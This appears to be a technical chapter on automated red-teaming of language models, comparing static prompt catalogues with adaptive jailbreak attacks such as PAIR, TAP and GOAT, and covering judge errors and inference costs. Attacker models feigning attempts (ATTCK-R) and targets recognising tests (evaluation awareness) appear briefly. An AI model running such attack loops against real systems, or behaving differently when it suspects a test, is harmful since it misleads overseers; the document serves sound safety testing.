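A model can recognise that it is probably being tested without having seen the prompt before. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) studied two families of open models that write out their reasoning. On public safety benchmarks, the models identified the prompt as a test in their reasoning in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

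If models refuse more often because they recognise a test, a fixed catalogue will make them look safer than they are in ordinary use. Researchers investigated this by suppressing the neurons most closely associated with models' statements that they were being tested. In one model, QwQ-32B, this reduced both the statements and refusals. The loss of the statements explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusal. Recognising a test and refusing a request thus seem to rely on some of the same neurons, which makes it hard to tell how much one causes the other.

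Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that simple classifiers applied to the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B could tell real test prompts from ordinary ones, and correctly identified current safety evaluations as tests. The model's internal activity therefore contains information that distinguishes the two, but this doesn't show how much that information affects its replies. Evidence from these open models also may not apply to the strongest commercial ones.

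### Keeping prompts secret or replacing them

MLCommons tries to protect its catalogue by letting only approved auditors and researchers see the attack prompts. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) rated 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on how well their design protects them from losing value over time. Only two scored above 28, and both kept test material private. AILuminate scored highest, at 75, while the attacks from Ganguli and colleagues scored 5. These scores are expert judgements about design, not measurements of contamination, and the rating team included someone who had worked on AILuminate.

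Keeping a catalogue secret makes its results harder for outsiders to check. Chao and colleagues favoured open release, partly because most attack code was already public and developers could train models to resist the archived prompts. That training could make users safer but the catalogue less useful as a test.

Another option is to replace the prompts regularly. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes a method that runs existing attacks on newer models and selects from the prompts those attacks produce. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) compares the idea to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. But replacing prompts means this year's score is no longer directly comparable with last year's. A tester can address this by running both versions of the catalogue on the same model before retiring the old one.

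### Why a failure on a public prompt still matters

Age and contamination weaken a clean result much more than they weaken a failure. If a model fails on a prompt that its developer could have found online or trained on, it has failed an easy test. Anyone can copy the prompt and exploit the weakness with almost no effort, and doing so requires no skill or attacker model.

Known attacks still work on many systems. Maple and colleagues tested eight open models using only existing attacks, with one message per attempt. Across the eight models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The increase averaged about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models.

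A failure from a catalogue also comes with the exact prompt that caused it. The developer can use that prompt to reproduce the problem, test a repair, and check after every later update that the weakness hasn't returned.

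## How an attacker model adapts during a run

An adaptive probe has to run step by step, whereas a tester can send a whole catalogue of static probes at once. In most adaptive probes, the attacker proposes an input, the target replies, the judge scores the reply, and the attacker revises the input. This loop repeats until the judge records a failure by the target or the attempt budget runs out.

If h is the history of the run so far, one step looks like this:

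xₜ = attacker(goal, h)

yₜ = target(xₜ)

sₜ = judge(goal, xₜ, yₜ)

The software then adds xₜ, yₜ and the score sₜ to h, and the next step begins. Each participant sees only part of this.

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Attacker | The goal, instructions on how to attack, and often some examples |
| Attacker | Target | The new input, without the reasoning behind it |
| Target | Judge | The reply, which the judge reads alongside the goal and usually the input |
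| Target and judge | Attacker | The reply and its score, added to the record of earlier attempts |

In the shop example, suppose the attacker's first message gets a polite refusal that mentions a $40 minimum. The judge, this time a language model that scores replies from 1 to 10, gives the refusal a 3 because the refusal confirms that a code exists. The attacker receives its own message, the refusal and the score, and builds its next message around the minimum order. The shop assistant receives only the attacker's messages.

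### PAIR, TAP and GOAT

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, is the simplest of the well-known designs. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), whose lead author later also led JailbreakBench, introduced it in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. It works as follows:

1. Give the attacker the goal and an empty history.
2. The attacker assesses its last attempt, if there was one, and writes a new prompt.
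3. The target answers the prompt in a fresh conversation.
4. The judge decides whether the answer is a failure. If it is, stop and save the prompt.
5. Otherwise, add the prompt, answer and score to the attacker's history and return to step 2, up to a fixed number of times.

The software runs several copies of this loop, called streams, in parallel. Chao and colleagues used 30 streams of at most three steps each. In their tests of streams with up to 12 steps, the first or second step was the most likely to succeed. With more than 50 steps, results got worse because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself.

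PAIR's streams don't share anything, so a promising line of attack gets no more effort than a hopeless one. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Tree of Attacks* with TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning. Each round has four stages:

1. For every line of attack still alive, the attacker writes several different revisions.
2. An evaluator model discards revisions that have drifted off the goal, before the target sees them.
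3. The target answers each remaining prompt in a fresh conversation, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the run.
4. If no answer scores 10, the software keeps the highest-scoring prompts and deletes the rest.

In the shop example, stage 2 would remove a message that had become an off-topic question about delivery times. The original settings allowed four revisions per line, ten surviving lines and ten rounds.

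Mehrotra and colleagues also tested each addition separately, using 50 goals and GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Full TAP succeeded on 84% of the goals. Without branching it succeeded on only 48%, even though they repeated that version 40 times and counted any success. Without the off-topic filter it succeeded on 72% and sent more than twice as many prompts. They think off-topic prompts sometimes filled all ten surviving places and pushed out the useful ones. The benefit of branching is clear (42 goals instead of 24), but the filter's effect on the success rate (42 instead of 36) is small enough to be chance.

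In PAIR and TAP the target starts afresh with every prompt, so neither shows how it behaves in a continuing conversation. GOAT, the Generative Offensive Agent Tester, does. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024), a team at Meta, described it in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*:

1. Give the attacker the goal and the definitions of seven known techniques.
2. The attacker writes an observation about the last reply, a thought about its progress, a strategy, and its next message.
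3. The software sends only the message to the target, which also sees the conversation so far.
4. Add the target's reply to both histories and return to step 2, up to five turns.
5. After the conversation ends, a judge scores each of the target's replies.

GOAT's attacker relies on its own observations during the conversation instead of a judge's scores, so a judge's mistakes can't affect the conversation. The drawback is that the conversation continues even after the target has failed.

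### From the original results to current use

These methods became known for success rates measured on models that are now obsolete. PAIR succeeded on 88% of goals against Vicuna, 48% against GPT-4 and none against Claude 2. TAP reached 90% on GPT-4, compared with 60% for PAIR in tests by the TAP team. GOAT reached 97% on Llama 3.1 and 88% on GPT-4 Turbo when allowed ten conversations per goal.

In 2026, researchers use PAIR and TAP mainly as standard tests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) ran TAP against three Claude models, with 7,826 harmful requests for each. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. The drop from 90% partly reflects Franco's smaller search and much stricter definition of success, but the newer models do refuse most of what TAP sends.

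Other researchers use the methods as one check among several. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) includes PAIR in a set of attacks on models trained with a new safety method. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapts TAP to prompt injection against models that use software tools. The adapted attack succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and less than 5% of the time against a robust frontier model. Testers can still run GOAT through the Strands toolkit.

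In all three designs, the attacker learns only through its history, and the model itself stays the same. Reinforcement learning changes the model by rewarding it when a judge scores the target's reply as a failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the attacker on single messages, which teaches a safety-trained model to stop refusing the task, and then on longer conversations, which teaches it to escalate and respond to the target. They could then train the attacker and defender in turn, holding one fixed while updating the other. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) applies TAP's idea during training. The attacker explores several continuations of a conversation, and the software prunes those that are malformed or off-topic. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tests its attacker on goals absent from training,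 because an attacker that has learned only a few kinds of harm is of little use for testing new ones.

### What the record of a run reveals

A success rate doesn't distinguish a target that fails on the first message from one that fails on the thirtieth, but the record of an adaptive run shows how many trials each failure took. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that TAP succeeded on 96% of goals against one model and needed an average of 25.4 trials per goal, while Crescendo succeeded on all of its goals and needed 9.4. The paper takes this as a sign that the model resists TAP's tree search better than it resists Crescendo. That may be true, but TAP also sends prompts in batches, which raises its count regardless of the target. Trial counts are easier to interpret when they compare different targets under the same attack.

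Counting successes by step shows how much of an "adaptive" result involved adapting. In Franco's TAP runs, the first step produced 247 of 477 successes on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1. These totals differ from the study's final counts of confirmed successes, so the shares are approximate. TAP's attacker writes its first batch of prompts before it has seen any reply, so about half of the successes probably did not depend on feedback.

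A conversational attack can show whether the target weakens as the conversation goes on. Pavlova and colleagues found that GOAT's success rate was much higher after several turns than after one. They suggest that the target's safety may vary with the length of the conversation, and that more turns give the attacker more chances to change approach. A tester can try to separate these explanations by sending a message that succeeded at turn five alone in a fresh conversation, provided it makes sense without the rest. If the message still succeeds, it did not need the earlier turns to weaken the target.

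A judge that only answers yes or no will miss gradual weakening in a target's safeguards. *ADVERSA* (2026), which studies how safeguards hold up across as many as ten rounds, uses a graded scale that separates a flat refusal from a soft one, which declines but acknowledges the topic or offers alternatives. A target that moves from flat to soft refusals has become somewhat less resistant, even though neither reply is a failure.

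Adaptive runs can also turn up failures that nobody had listed, though the goal limits how surprising they can be. With a goal such as "reveal the discount code", the attacker can choose only how to reach it. In GOAT's successful conversations with Llama 3.1, the attacker overwhelmingly started with a hypothetical scenario but used a wider mix of techniques by the final turn. The team had supplied the techniques but left their order to the attacker. A looser goal allows more surprising failures. Perez and colleagues asked only for offensive replies, and their attacker came up with questions about being invisible, which few people would have thought to include in a catalogue.

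### A weak attacker makes a target look safe

An adaptive attack can fail because the target is safe or because the attacker is incompetent. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much the attacker matters. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using 22 open models as attackers and 29 models as targets. They ran each pair on the first 50 HarmBench requests with PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, which rephrases requests persuasively. Each attack had up to 25 tries per request, and a separate judge scored every reply afterwards.

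The attackers' average success rate rose almost in a straight line with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models' scores. It fell slowly as the target's score approached the attacker's, then quickly once the target was ahead. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to each target, and the median curve is:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

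Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches out the differences between percentages near 0 and 100. For a target that scores 60% on the exam, the curve predicts a success rate of 2% from an attacker that scores 20%, 10% from one that scores 40%, and 31% from one that scores 60%. A tester who had only the weakest of these attackers would therefore report a success rate about fifteen times lower than a tester who used the strongest against the same target.

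The curve is a rough guide. Four early Llama models resisted much more capable attackers, probably because of unusually heavy safety training, and the median excludes them. Exam scores also measure attacking skill only indirectly, so a small model trained specifically to attack could do far better than its score suggests. Scores on social-science questions tracked success more closely than scores on science and mathematics. That would make sense if persuasion matters, but the study can't show that one causes the other.

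To keep a weak attacker from making a target look robust, testers can use the strongest attacker available, name it alongside the result, and repeat the test when a much stronger open model comes out. They can also run the same attacker against a target with known weaknesses. If it can't break that target, its failure against the new one is little evidence of robustness.

A tester who wants to compare targets also has to keep the attacker the same. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with one Qwen model, then attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer one, so Fable 5.1's higher failure rate may be partly due to a better attacker. Franco acknowledges that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but nobody has done it.

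### Attackers that refuse the job

Most commercial models have been trained not to write attacks, so even a capable model may refuse to act as the attacker. In preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA*, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Chao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, as the attacker in PAIR, broke Vicuna on 69% of goals. Two smaller open models did better, with Mixtral at 88% and Vicuna, attacking itself, at 78%. They suggest that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and because it had trouble producing the required format.

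When the attacker model openly refuses, the failure is easy to spot because it usually breaks the software. *ATTCK-R* (2026) describes a less obvious failure, in which the attacker fills in every field correctly but never makes a real attempt. The judge correctly marks the resulting long, harmless conversation as safe, and unless somebody reads it, the target gets credit for resisting an attack.

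Most researchers now choose attackers without safety restrictions. Pavlova and colleagues used a model trained to be helpful regardless of safety, Franco used open models with their refusals removed, and Panfilov and colleagues retrained all their attackers to remove refusals before comparing them. Retraining doesn't always prevent refusals. *ADVERSA*'s custom attacker was trained on single messages and still sometimes refused or drifted from its goal in longer conversations. Testers should therefore count attacker refusals separately and leave those runs out of the target's score.

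### Searches that settle on a few patterns

Once a strategy works, there is little to make an attacker model try another. PAIR's instructions come in three versions, based on role-play, logical appeal and appeals to authority. Against Vicuna, the role-play version produced 82 of PAIR's 88 successes. Running more streams doesn't necessarily add variety. Mehrotra and colleagues found that many of PAIR's first prompts used nearly identical strategies, and they suspect the cause is that every stream starts from the same history.

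Similarity among attempts matters most when a developer uses the results to repair the target. Eighty successes that all rely on role-play might exploit a single weakness, and training against them could leave other weaknesses in place. Similarity also limits what a developer can conclude from a failed run, because 30 similar attempts test a much narrower range of attacks than 30 different ones.

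TAP's branching is one remedy, because each branch builds up its own history, which leads the attacker to write different prompts. A tester can also give the streams different starting instructions, or train the attacker with rewards for variety as well as success. Whatever the method, the number of distinct approaches that worked is worth reporting alongside the success rate.

### Optimising against a judge

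Every judge makes mistakes, and the chance of at least one grows with the length of the search. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If its errors were independent, an attacker with 60 attempts would have a 45% chance of at least one false success.

In practice, a judge's errors cluster on borderline replies. Mehrotra and colleagues put the false-positive rate of their GPT-4 judge at 13%, yet the judge recorded successes on only 4% of goals against Llama 2, after an average of 66 attempts at each. Outright refusals are presumably easy to recognise. But an attacker that revises its prompts to raise its score tends to move the replies away from refusal and towards the cases that the judge gets wrong.

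In Franco's tests, a fast scorer guided each attack, and five models from different companies then re-examined every success it had flagged. A success counted only if at least four of them agreed. For PAIR against Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed just 15.5% of the flagged successes. The confirmed success rate was 7.7% of all attempts, so the scorer must have flagged about half of them. For TAP against Fable 5.1, with a different scorer, the panel confirmed 93.8%. The scorer's error varies too much between set-ups for a tester to apply a standard discount.

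Panels of model judges can also be unreliable, because the judges may disagree widely or make the same mistakes. Franco's most lenient judge confirmed 66.5% of the flagged replies and the strictest 20.0%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that agreement between judges does not guarantee that they are right. When all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining one was usually wrong too. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, the four judges did little better than chance.

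That last result sounds worse than it is, because people labelled only the replies that another judge had flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out most of the easy refusals, which judges usually get right. But flagged replies are the ones counted as successes when calculating a success rate. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 random variations of each request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false positives. The human ratings also showed no consistent rise in harm as the attacks progressed, even though they were supposed to be improving.

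The original PAIR algorithm returns the judge's score to the attacker, so the attack can optimise against its judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* nevertheless classes PAIR as an attack that doesn't.

The first remedy is to use one judge to guide the attack and another to produce the final score. Panfilov and colleagues let each attacker guide itself but had a different judge score every reply afterwards. With two small attackers running PAIR, changing the guiding judge barely changed the share of goals on which at least one of the 25 tries succeeded. A better guiding judge only helped pick the most promising prompt. This suggests testers can use a cheap judge to guide the attack and spend their money on the final one.

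Scoring every reply also catches successes missed by the judge guiding the attacker. The judge that Chao and colleagues chose for PAIR missed 47% of jailbreaks in their check, and after each miss the attacker revises a prompt that has already worked. Franco's panel saw only the flagged replies, so it could remove false successes but not recover missed ones.

The other remedy is to have people check a sample of the successes. Suppose an attack appears to succeed on 80 of 200 goals, and reviewers confirm 30 of the 40 successes they read. The estimated rate falls from 40% to 30%. Collecting several flagged replies for each goal, instead of stopping at the first, makes it more likely that at least one is real. Reviewers have to read the whole reply. Franco read a sample of confirmed successes from a persuasion attack and found that about a fifth opened with something like a refusal or a lesson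 and then supplied the harmful content.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming studies and finds that only three used human annotators to decide what was harmful.

### Why reruns differ

Repeating an adaptive attack on the same target can produce a different result. PAIR deliberately adds randomness to the attacker's prompts but not to the target's replies. A difference in the wording of an early prompt can change the target's reply, the score that reply receives and the rest of the run. The randomness is needed because parallel streams with the same instructions would otherwise all start with the same prompt.

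*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) repeated six of its tests three times each with identical settings. The standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points and averaged 7.1. This spread is consistent with only six to ten tasks per test, where one extra success would move the rate by at least ten points. More tasks per test would give steadier rates.

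Some searches vary far more. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) tests Go-Explore, a search method that returns to promising situations and explores from there. In one configuration, five runs with different random seeds averaged 4.6 findings, but one run produced 16 of the 23 total findings. Anyone who ran only that seed would have overestimated the method's productivity, since its result was more than three times the five-run average. The average stabilized after three or four seeds, but five runs are too few to make that a rule.

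A published error bar may not include variation from the attack's own randomness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* trains its models several times and reports how much the results differ, but this spread reflects differences between training runs, not between attack runs. With PAIR run on only 40 goals, the omitted variation could be large.

To account for variation between runs, testers can repeat the whole attack with new random seeds and report the spread. GOAT instead holds ten conversations per goal and counts the goal as achieved if any of them succeeds, which gives the attacker extra attempts. Testers who use this approach can report the success rate both by conversation and by goal.

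## Where the inference cost comes from

A tester can estimate the cost of a run before starting it by counting model calls. In a static run, each prompt needs one call to the target and one to the judge:

static cost = goals × prompts per goal × (target call + judge call)

An adaptive run also calls the attacker model at every step:

adaptive cost = goals × average steps per goal × (attacker call + target call + judge call)

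*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the inference used by attacks in the same way. For an attack that applies saved templates, it counts inference by the target and the judge at each step. For PAIR, it also counts inference by the attacker.

### Counting the calls

Suppose a tester has 100 goals. A static test that sends five saved prompts per goal makes 500 calls to the target model and 500 calls to the judge, or 1,000 in all.

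The adaptive version allows up to 20 steps per goal and stops as soon as the judge records a failure. If 60% of the goals succeed, at step 6 on average, and the other 40% run to the limit, the average is:

0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 20 = 11.6 steps per goal

Over 100 goals that makes 1,160 steps and, at three calls each, 3,480 calls.

If the developer makes the target safer, so that the adaptive attack succeeds on only 10% of the goals, still at step 6 on average, the average across all goals rises to 18.6 steps and the total to 5,580 calls. The static run still makes 1,000 calls, because it sends every prompt regardless of the target's replies.

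An adaptive test therefore needs more calls as the target gets safer, up to 6,000 here if nothing succeeds. The number of calls per successful goal rises much faster than the total, from 58 in the 60% case to 558 in the 10% case.

The 10% case is more realistic for the strongest models. In Franco's tests, TAP succeeded in 5% to 9% of its attempts against three Claude models released in 2026.

Some tools make more than three calls per step. In the Strands Agents toolkit, the judge model checks each attacker message for a refusal before the software sends it. With that extra check, the two adaptive runs would need 4,640 and 7,440 calls.

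### What a static run still pays for

Static probes avoid only the attacker's share of the inference cost, because the prompts already exist. The target still has to answer them, and the judge still has to read the answers.

The judge can cost more to run than the target. In the experiments by Ehghaghi and colleagues, the target's replies averaged 180 to 320 tokens, while the judge read about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per call, presumably including long scoring instructions. A tester can avoid most of this cost when a simple rule, such as the string search for HARVEST15, is enough.

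By default, garak sends each prompt five times, so 500 prompts require 2,500 calls to the target. If a model judged every reply, the static run would make 5,000 calls in total, more than the adaptive run against the weaker target.

Very long prompts can also make a static attack use more tokens than an adaptive one. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports how many tokens several attacks used per goal on 80 HarmBench requests. Against the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a static attack with short prompts used 2,865 tokens, and a small version of PAIR, an adaptive attack, used 62,767. Another static attack, which puts 256 examples in front of each request, used 105,364.

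The tester or somebody else also has to pay for writing the catalogue, though this is a labour cost and not an inference cost. If a person spent ten minutes on each of the 500 prompts, the writing would take about 83 hours. At $60 an hour, it would cost $5,000, far more than the model calls in either kind of run.

If a model wrote the prompts in a catalogue, creating the catalogue also required inference. For example, the prompts in garak's TAPCached came from an earlier run that used all three models.

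The cost of making a catalogue matters less each time somebody reuses it:

cost per run = (cost of making the catalogue ÷ number of runs) + cost of running it

A $5,000 prompt catalogue adds $50 to each run if the team uses it 100 times. A public catalogue adds nothing because someone else paid for it, but models may have learned its prompts. An attacker model can also have one-off costs, especially if the tester trains it before the run.

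### How much resistance adds

In *For Research Purpose Only*, adaptive attacks used more tokens against more resistant targets. The PAIR runs used three streams of up to five steps each, or at most 15 steps per goal.

| Target | PAIR's success rate | Tokens per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 15,259 |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 24,588 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 41% | 40,513 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 36,564 |
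| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 30% | 41,929 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 44,265 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9% | 62,767 |

PAIR used about four times as many tokens on the most resistant model as on the least resistant. Some of the difference may come from the length of the models' replies. This link between resistance and token use doesn't appear on a second set of 50 requests, where PAIR failed on almost every model and used between 48,000 and 69,000 tokens per goal. It used about 64,000 even on Qwen2.5-7B, where its success rate was 42% according to one judge.

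Published query counts can leave out the queries used in failed attacks. Chao and colleagues reported that PAIR averaged 10 queries per success against Vicuna and 56 against Llama 2, but those averages cover only the goals on which PAIR succeeded. It failed on 12 of 100 goals against Vicuna and 96 of 100 against Llama 2, and each failure could use the full budget of 90 queries. The reported difference of less than six times can therefore understate how many more queries each success against Llama 2 requires.

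If every failure did use the full budget, the totals would be:

Vicuna: 88 × 10 + 12 × 90 = 1,960 queries

Llama 2: 4 × 56 + 96 × 90 = 8,864 queries

PAIR used about 22 queries per success against Vicuna and 2,216 against Llama 2, a hundredfold difference. It had no successes against Claude 2, so the published table has no queries-per-success figure for that model, though the attack could have sent as many as 9,000 queries.

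Mehrotra and colleagues include failed attacks in their averages so that the figures reflect what someone would send when using the method on new goals. By that measure, TAP sent an average of 11.8 prompts per goal to Vicuna and 116.2 to Claude 3 Opus. The models' resistance doesn't fully explain the differences in prompt counts. TAP succeeded on only 4% of goals against Llama 2 and 60% against Opus, yet it sent Llama 2 far fewer prompts, an average of 66.4 per goal. TAP may have discarded more prompts as off-topic before querying Llama 2.

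### Why later steps cost more

Counting calls treats them all as equal, but the attacker's calls usually get longer during a run. In PAIR, the attacker rereads its whole history before writing each new prompt. Suppose its instructions take s tokens and each completed step adds h tokens to the history. The first call needs s input tokens, the second s + h, the third s + 2h, and so on. For k steps, the total is:

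ks + hk(k − 1)/2

With s = 1,000 and h = 500, five steps use 10,000 input tokens and 20 steps use 115,000. The longer run has four times as many steps but uses 11.5 times as many tokens, because the second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Many short streams use fewer attacker input tokens than one long one. At these sizes, PAIR's 30 streams of three steps would need 135,000 attacker input tokens, while a single stream of 90 steps would need about 2.1 million. Chao and colleagues chose short streams because the early steps were the most likely to succeed.

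In PAIR and TAP, the target sees each prompt in a fresh conversation, so its input doesn't grow as the attack continues. In GOAT and Crescendo, the target, like the attacker, processes the conversation again at every turn. That can be expensive, because the tester can switch to a cheaper attacker but can't change the target without testing something else.

Shortening the attacker's history reduces the number of input tokens. The TAP probe in garak has a setting for how many recent exchanges to keep, and the default is one. Keeping only the last exchange would reduce the input for 20 steps from 115,000 tokens to 29,500, but the attacker then can't use anything older and may repeat a failed idea.

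### The most that TAP can cost

TAP's branching makes its worst case much larger than a single chain's. With the original settings of four revisions, ten surviving prompts and ten rounds, and assuming that the search starts from one root and the relevance check removes nothing, the attacker calls add up as follows:

1. In round 1, the attacker writes 4 prompts. All of them survive, because 4 is below the limit of 10.
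2. In round 2, it writes four revisions of each, or 16 prompts. The software keeps the best 10.
3. In each of rounds 3 to 10, it writes four revisions of 10 prompts, or 40.

4 + 16 + (8 × 40) = 340 attacker calls per goal

Each of the 340 prompts also needs a relevance check, a reply from the target and a score, which brings the maximum to 1,360 calls per goal, or 136,000 for 100 goals. The 20-step chain in the earlier example makes at most 6,000.

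Mehrotra and colleagues give a looser limit of 400 target queries, the product of the width, the branching factor and the number of rounds. This assumes that the search starts with ten prompts. They also give a more exact formula, but it sums over eleven rounds instead of ten and comes to 380.

Real runs usually stop far below the ceiling. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP sent an average of 22.5 prompts per goal, but that figure leaves out calls to the other two models. If half of the attacker's prompts were off-topic, 22.5 target calls would imply 45 attacker calls, 45 relevance checks and 22.5 scores. The total would be 135 calls, six times the published figure.

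Garak's default TAP settings match the original ones, and the software allows up to five attempts at producing each attack prompt. If every prompt needed all five, the attacker model alone would make 1,700 calls. The documentation lists the same branching, width and depth for garak's PAIR probe, but with two streams instead of one, so the probe may not stay within the original PAIR's 90-query limit.

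An adaptive attack can take a lot of compute even without an attacker model. GCG edits a prompt token by token, using the target's internal calculations to choose each change. Chao and colleagues estimate that it needs about 256,000 queries per goal and 1.8 hours on a data-centre chip. PAIR took an average of 34 seconds to find a successful prompt for Vicuna.

### The example in dollars

The early papers reported low costs. PAIR cost about 2.6 cents per successful attack against Vicuna, and TAP cost less than $3 per goal against several commercial models. These figures don't show which search is cheaper, because the targets and judges were different. TAP used GPT-4 as its judge, while PAIR used Llama Guard, a much smaller open model.

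At November 2026 prices, the example with 100 goals is also affordable. Suppose all three roles use a model at GPT-6.2 Sol's price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. This price stands in for whatever the tester actually pays, since a commercial model might refuse to be the attacker. The call sizes are:

- **Target:** 900 input tokens and 200 output tokens, as in the shop example, costing $0.0038.
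- **Judge:** 2,000 input tokens, in line with the range from Ehghaghi and colleagues, and 50 output tokens, costing $0.0045.
- **Attacker:** 1,000 input tokens at the first step and 500 more at each later one, plus 300 output tokens per call.

If every successful goal succeeds at exactly step 6, the bills are:

| | Static | Adaptive, 60% of goals succeed | Adaptive, 10% of goals succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
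| Steps | 500 | 1,160 | 1,860 |
| Calls | 1,000 | 3,480 | 5,580 |
| Attacker | $0 | $14.30 | $26.55 |
| Target | $1.90 | $4.41 | $7.07 |
| Judge | $2.25 | $5.22 | $8.37 |
| Total | $4.15 | $23.93 | $41.99 |

The adaptive runs make 3.5 and 5.6 times as many calls as the static run, but cost 5.8 and 10.1 times as much. The attacker accounts for most of the difference. Its input alone costs $20.97 in the 10% case, half of the total, because 90 of the 100 runs last long enough to build up a full history.

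A target that reasons before answering lowers the ratio of adaptive to static cost. If it generated 1,000 hidden tokens for each reply, every target call would cost another cent. The static bill would rise to $9.15 and the larger adaptive bill to $60.59, so the adaptive run would cost 6.6 times as much as the static one instead of 10.1 times.

A company that tests one product once could easily pay any of these bills. The ratio matters more to a team that tests thousands of goals on every new version of a model. At the same prices, testing 10,000 goals costs $415 with the static run and $4,199 with the adaptive one.

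### Ways to reduce the bill

The simplest way to reduce the number of calls is to stop working on a goal after the first successful attack, but this helps least when few attacks succeed, which is when runs make the most calls. Without early stopping, both adaptive runs would make 6,000 calls. Stopping early cuts that number by 42% when attacks succeed on 60% of the goals, but by only 7% when they succeed on 10%.

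A static run can stop early too. If the second prompt succeeded for 60% of the goals, the tester would send 320 prompts instead of 500, but would lose the full prompt-by-prompt record, which is useful for comparing versions of a target.

The stopping rule affects how much inference an attack uses. By default, Crescendo in the Strands Agents toolkit stops when a reply scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the final evaluator uses a threshold of 0.3 to decide whether the target failed. An attack can therefore continue after a reply that would already count as a failure. The extra steps may uncover a more serious failure, but a tester who only wants to know whether the target fails doesn't need them.

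Lowering the maximum number of steps reduces the number of calls even when no attack succeeds. The Strands versions of GOAT and PAIR stop after five turns by default. In the 100-goal example, a five-step limit would cap the run at 1,500 calls but would miss any failure that needed more steps.

Pruning adds a call in order to avoid two others. TAP's relevance check costs something for every prompt, but each off-topic prompt it removes saves a target call and a score. If a share q of the prompts is off-topic, the check pays for itself when:

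cost of one check < q × (target call + judge call)

At the example's prices, and with half of the prompts off-topic, a check saves money if it costs less than about $0.004. That buys roughly 2,000 input tokens, more than enough to compare a short prompt with the goal.

The saving can be larger than the formula's estimate. Mehrotra and colleagues found that an off-topic prompt in the attacker's history makes the next prompt more likely to be off-topic too. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the check cut the average number of target queries from 55.4 to 22.5.

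#### Smaller attackers

Using a cheap attacker seems an obvious way to save money, since the attacker is the largest expense in the example. If the attacker and judge were both priced like Claude Haiku 5.5, at a twentieth of GPT-6.2 Sol's price, the cost of the static run would fall to $2.01 and the costs of the adaptive runs to $5.38 and $8.81, which are 2.7 and 4.4 times the static cost.

The ratio can't fall much further, because the adaptive runs would still make 2.3 and 3.7 times as many target and judge calls as the static runs even if the attacker added no inference cost.

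These calculations assume that the cheap attacker succeeds in as few queries, which it may not. In tests by Chao and colleagues, Mixtral as the attacker needed 10 queries per success against Vicuna. Vicuna, a smaller model, needed 20 as the attacker and succeeded on fewer goals.

Suppose a call to the larger attacker costs a, a call to the smaller one costs a quarter of that, and the target and judge together cost b per step. Ignoring the failed goals, the costs per success are:

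larger attacker: 10 × (a + b) = 10a + 10b

smaller attacker: 20 × (a/4 + b) = 5a + 20b

The smaller attacker is cheaper only if a is more than twice b. Otherwise, the extra target and judge calls cost more than the tester saves on the attacker.

The atkgen probe in garak uses very little compute for its attacker, a GPT-2 model that runs on an ordinary processor. By default, it holds five conversations of up to five calls each, for at most 25 attacker calls. Such a weak attacker can easily make a target look safer than it is, and the compute saved matters little if the tester has to repeat the run with a better attacker.

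#### Prompt caching

Caching reduces the cost of rereading. When a new input begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the company can reuse its earlier processing and charge less for the matching part. This works well for an attacker's history, because each input repeats the last one and adds a single exchange.

Over 20 steps, the attacker in the example reads 115,000 input tokens, but only 10,500 of them are new. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the attacker's input would cost the same as 20,950 tokens at full price, or 82% less. The adaptive bill in the 10% case would fall from $41.99 to $24.88, ignoring any charge for storing the text.

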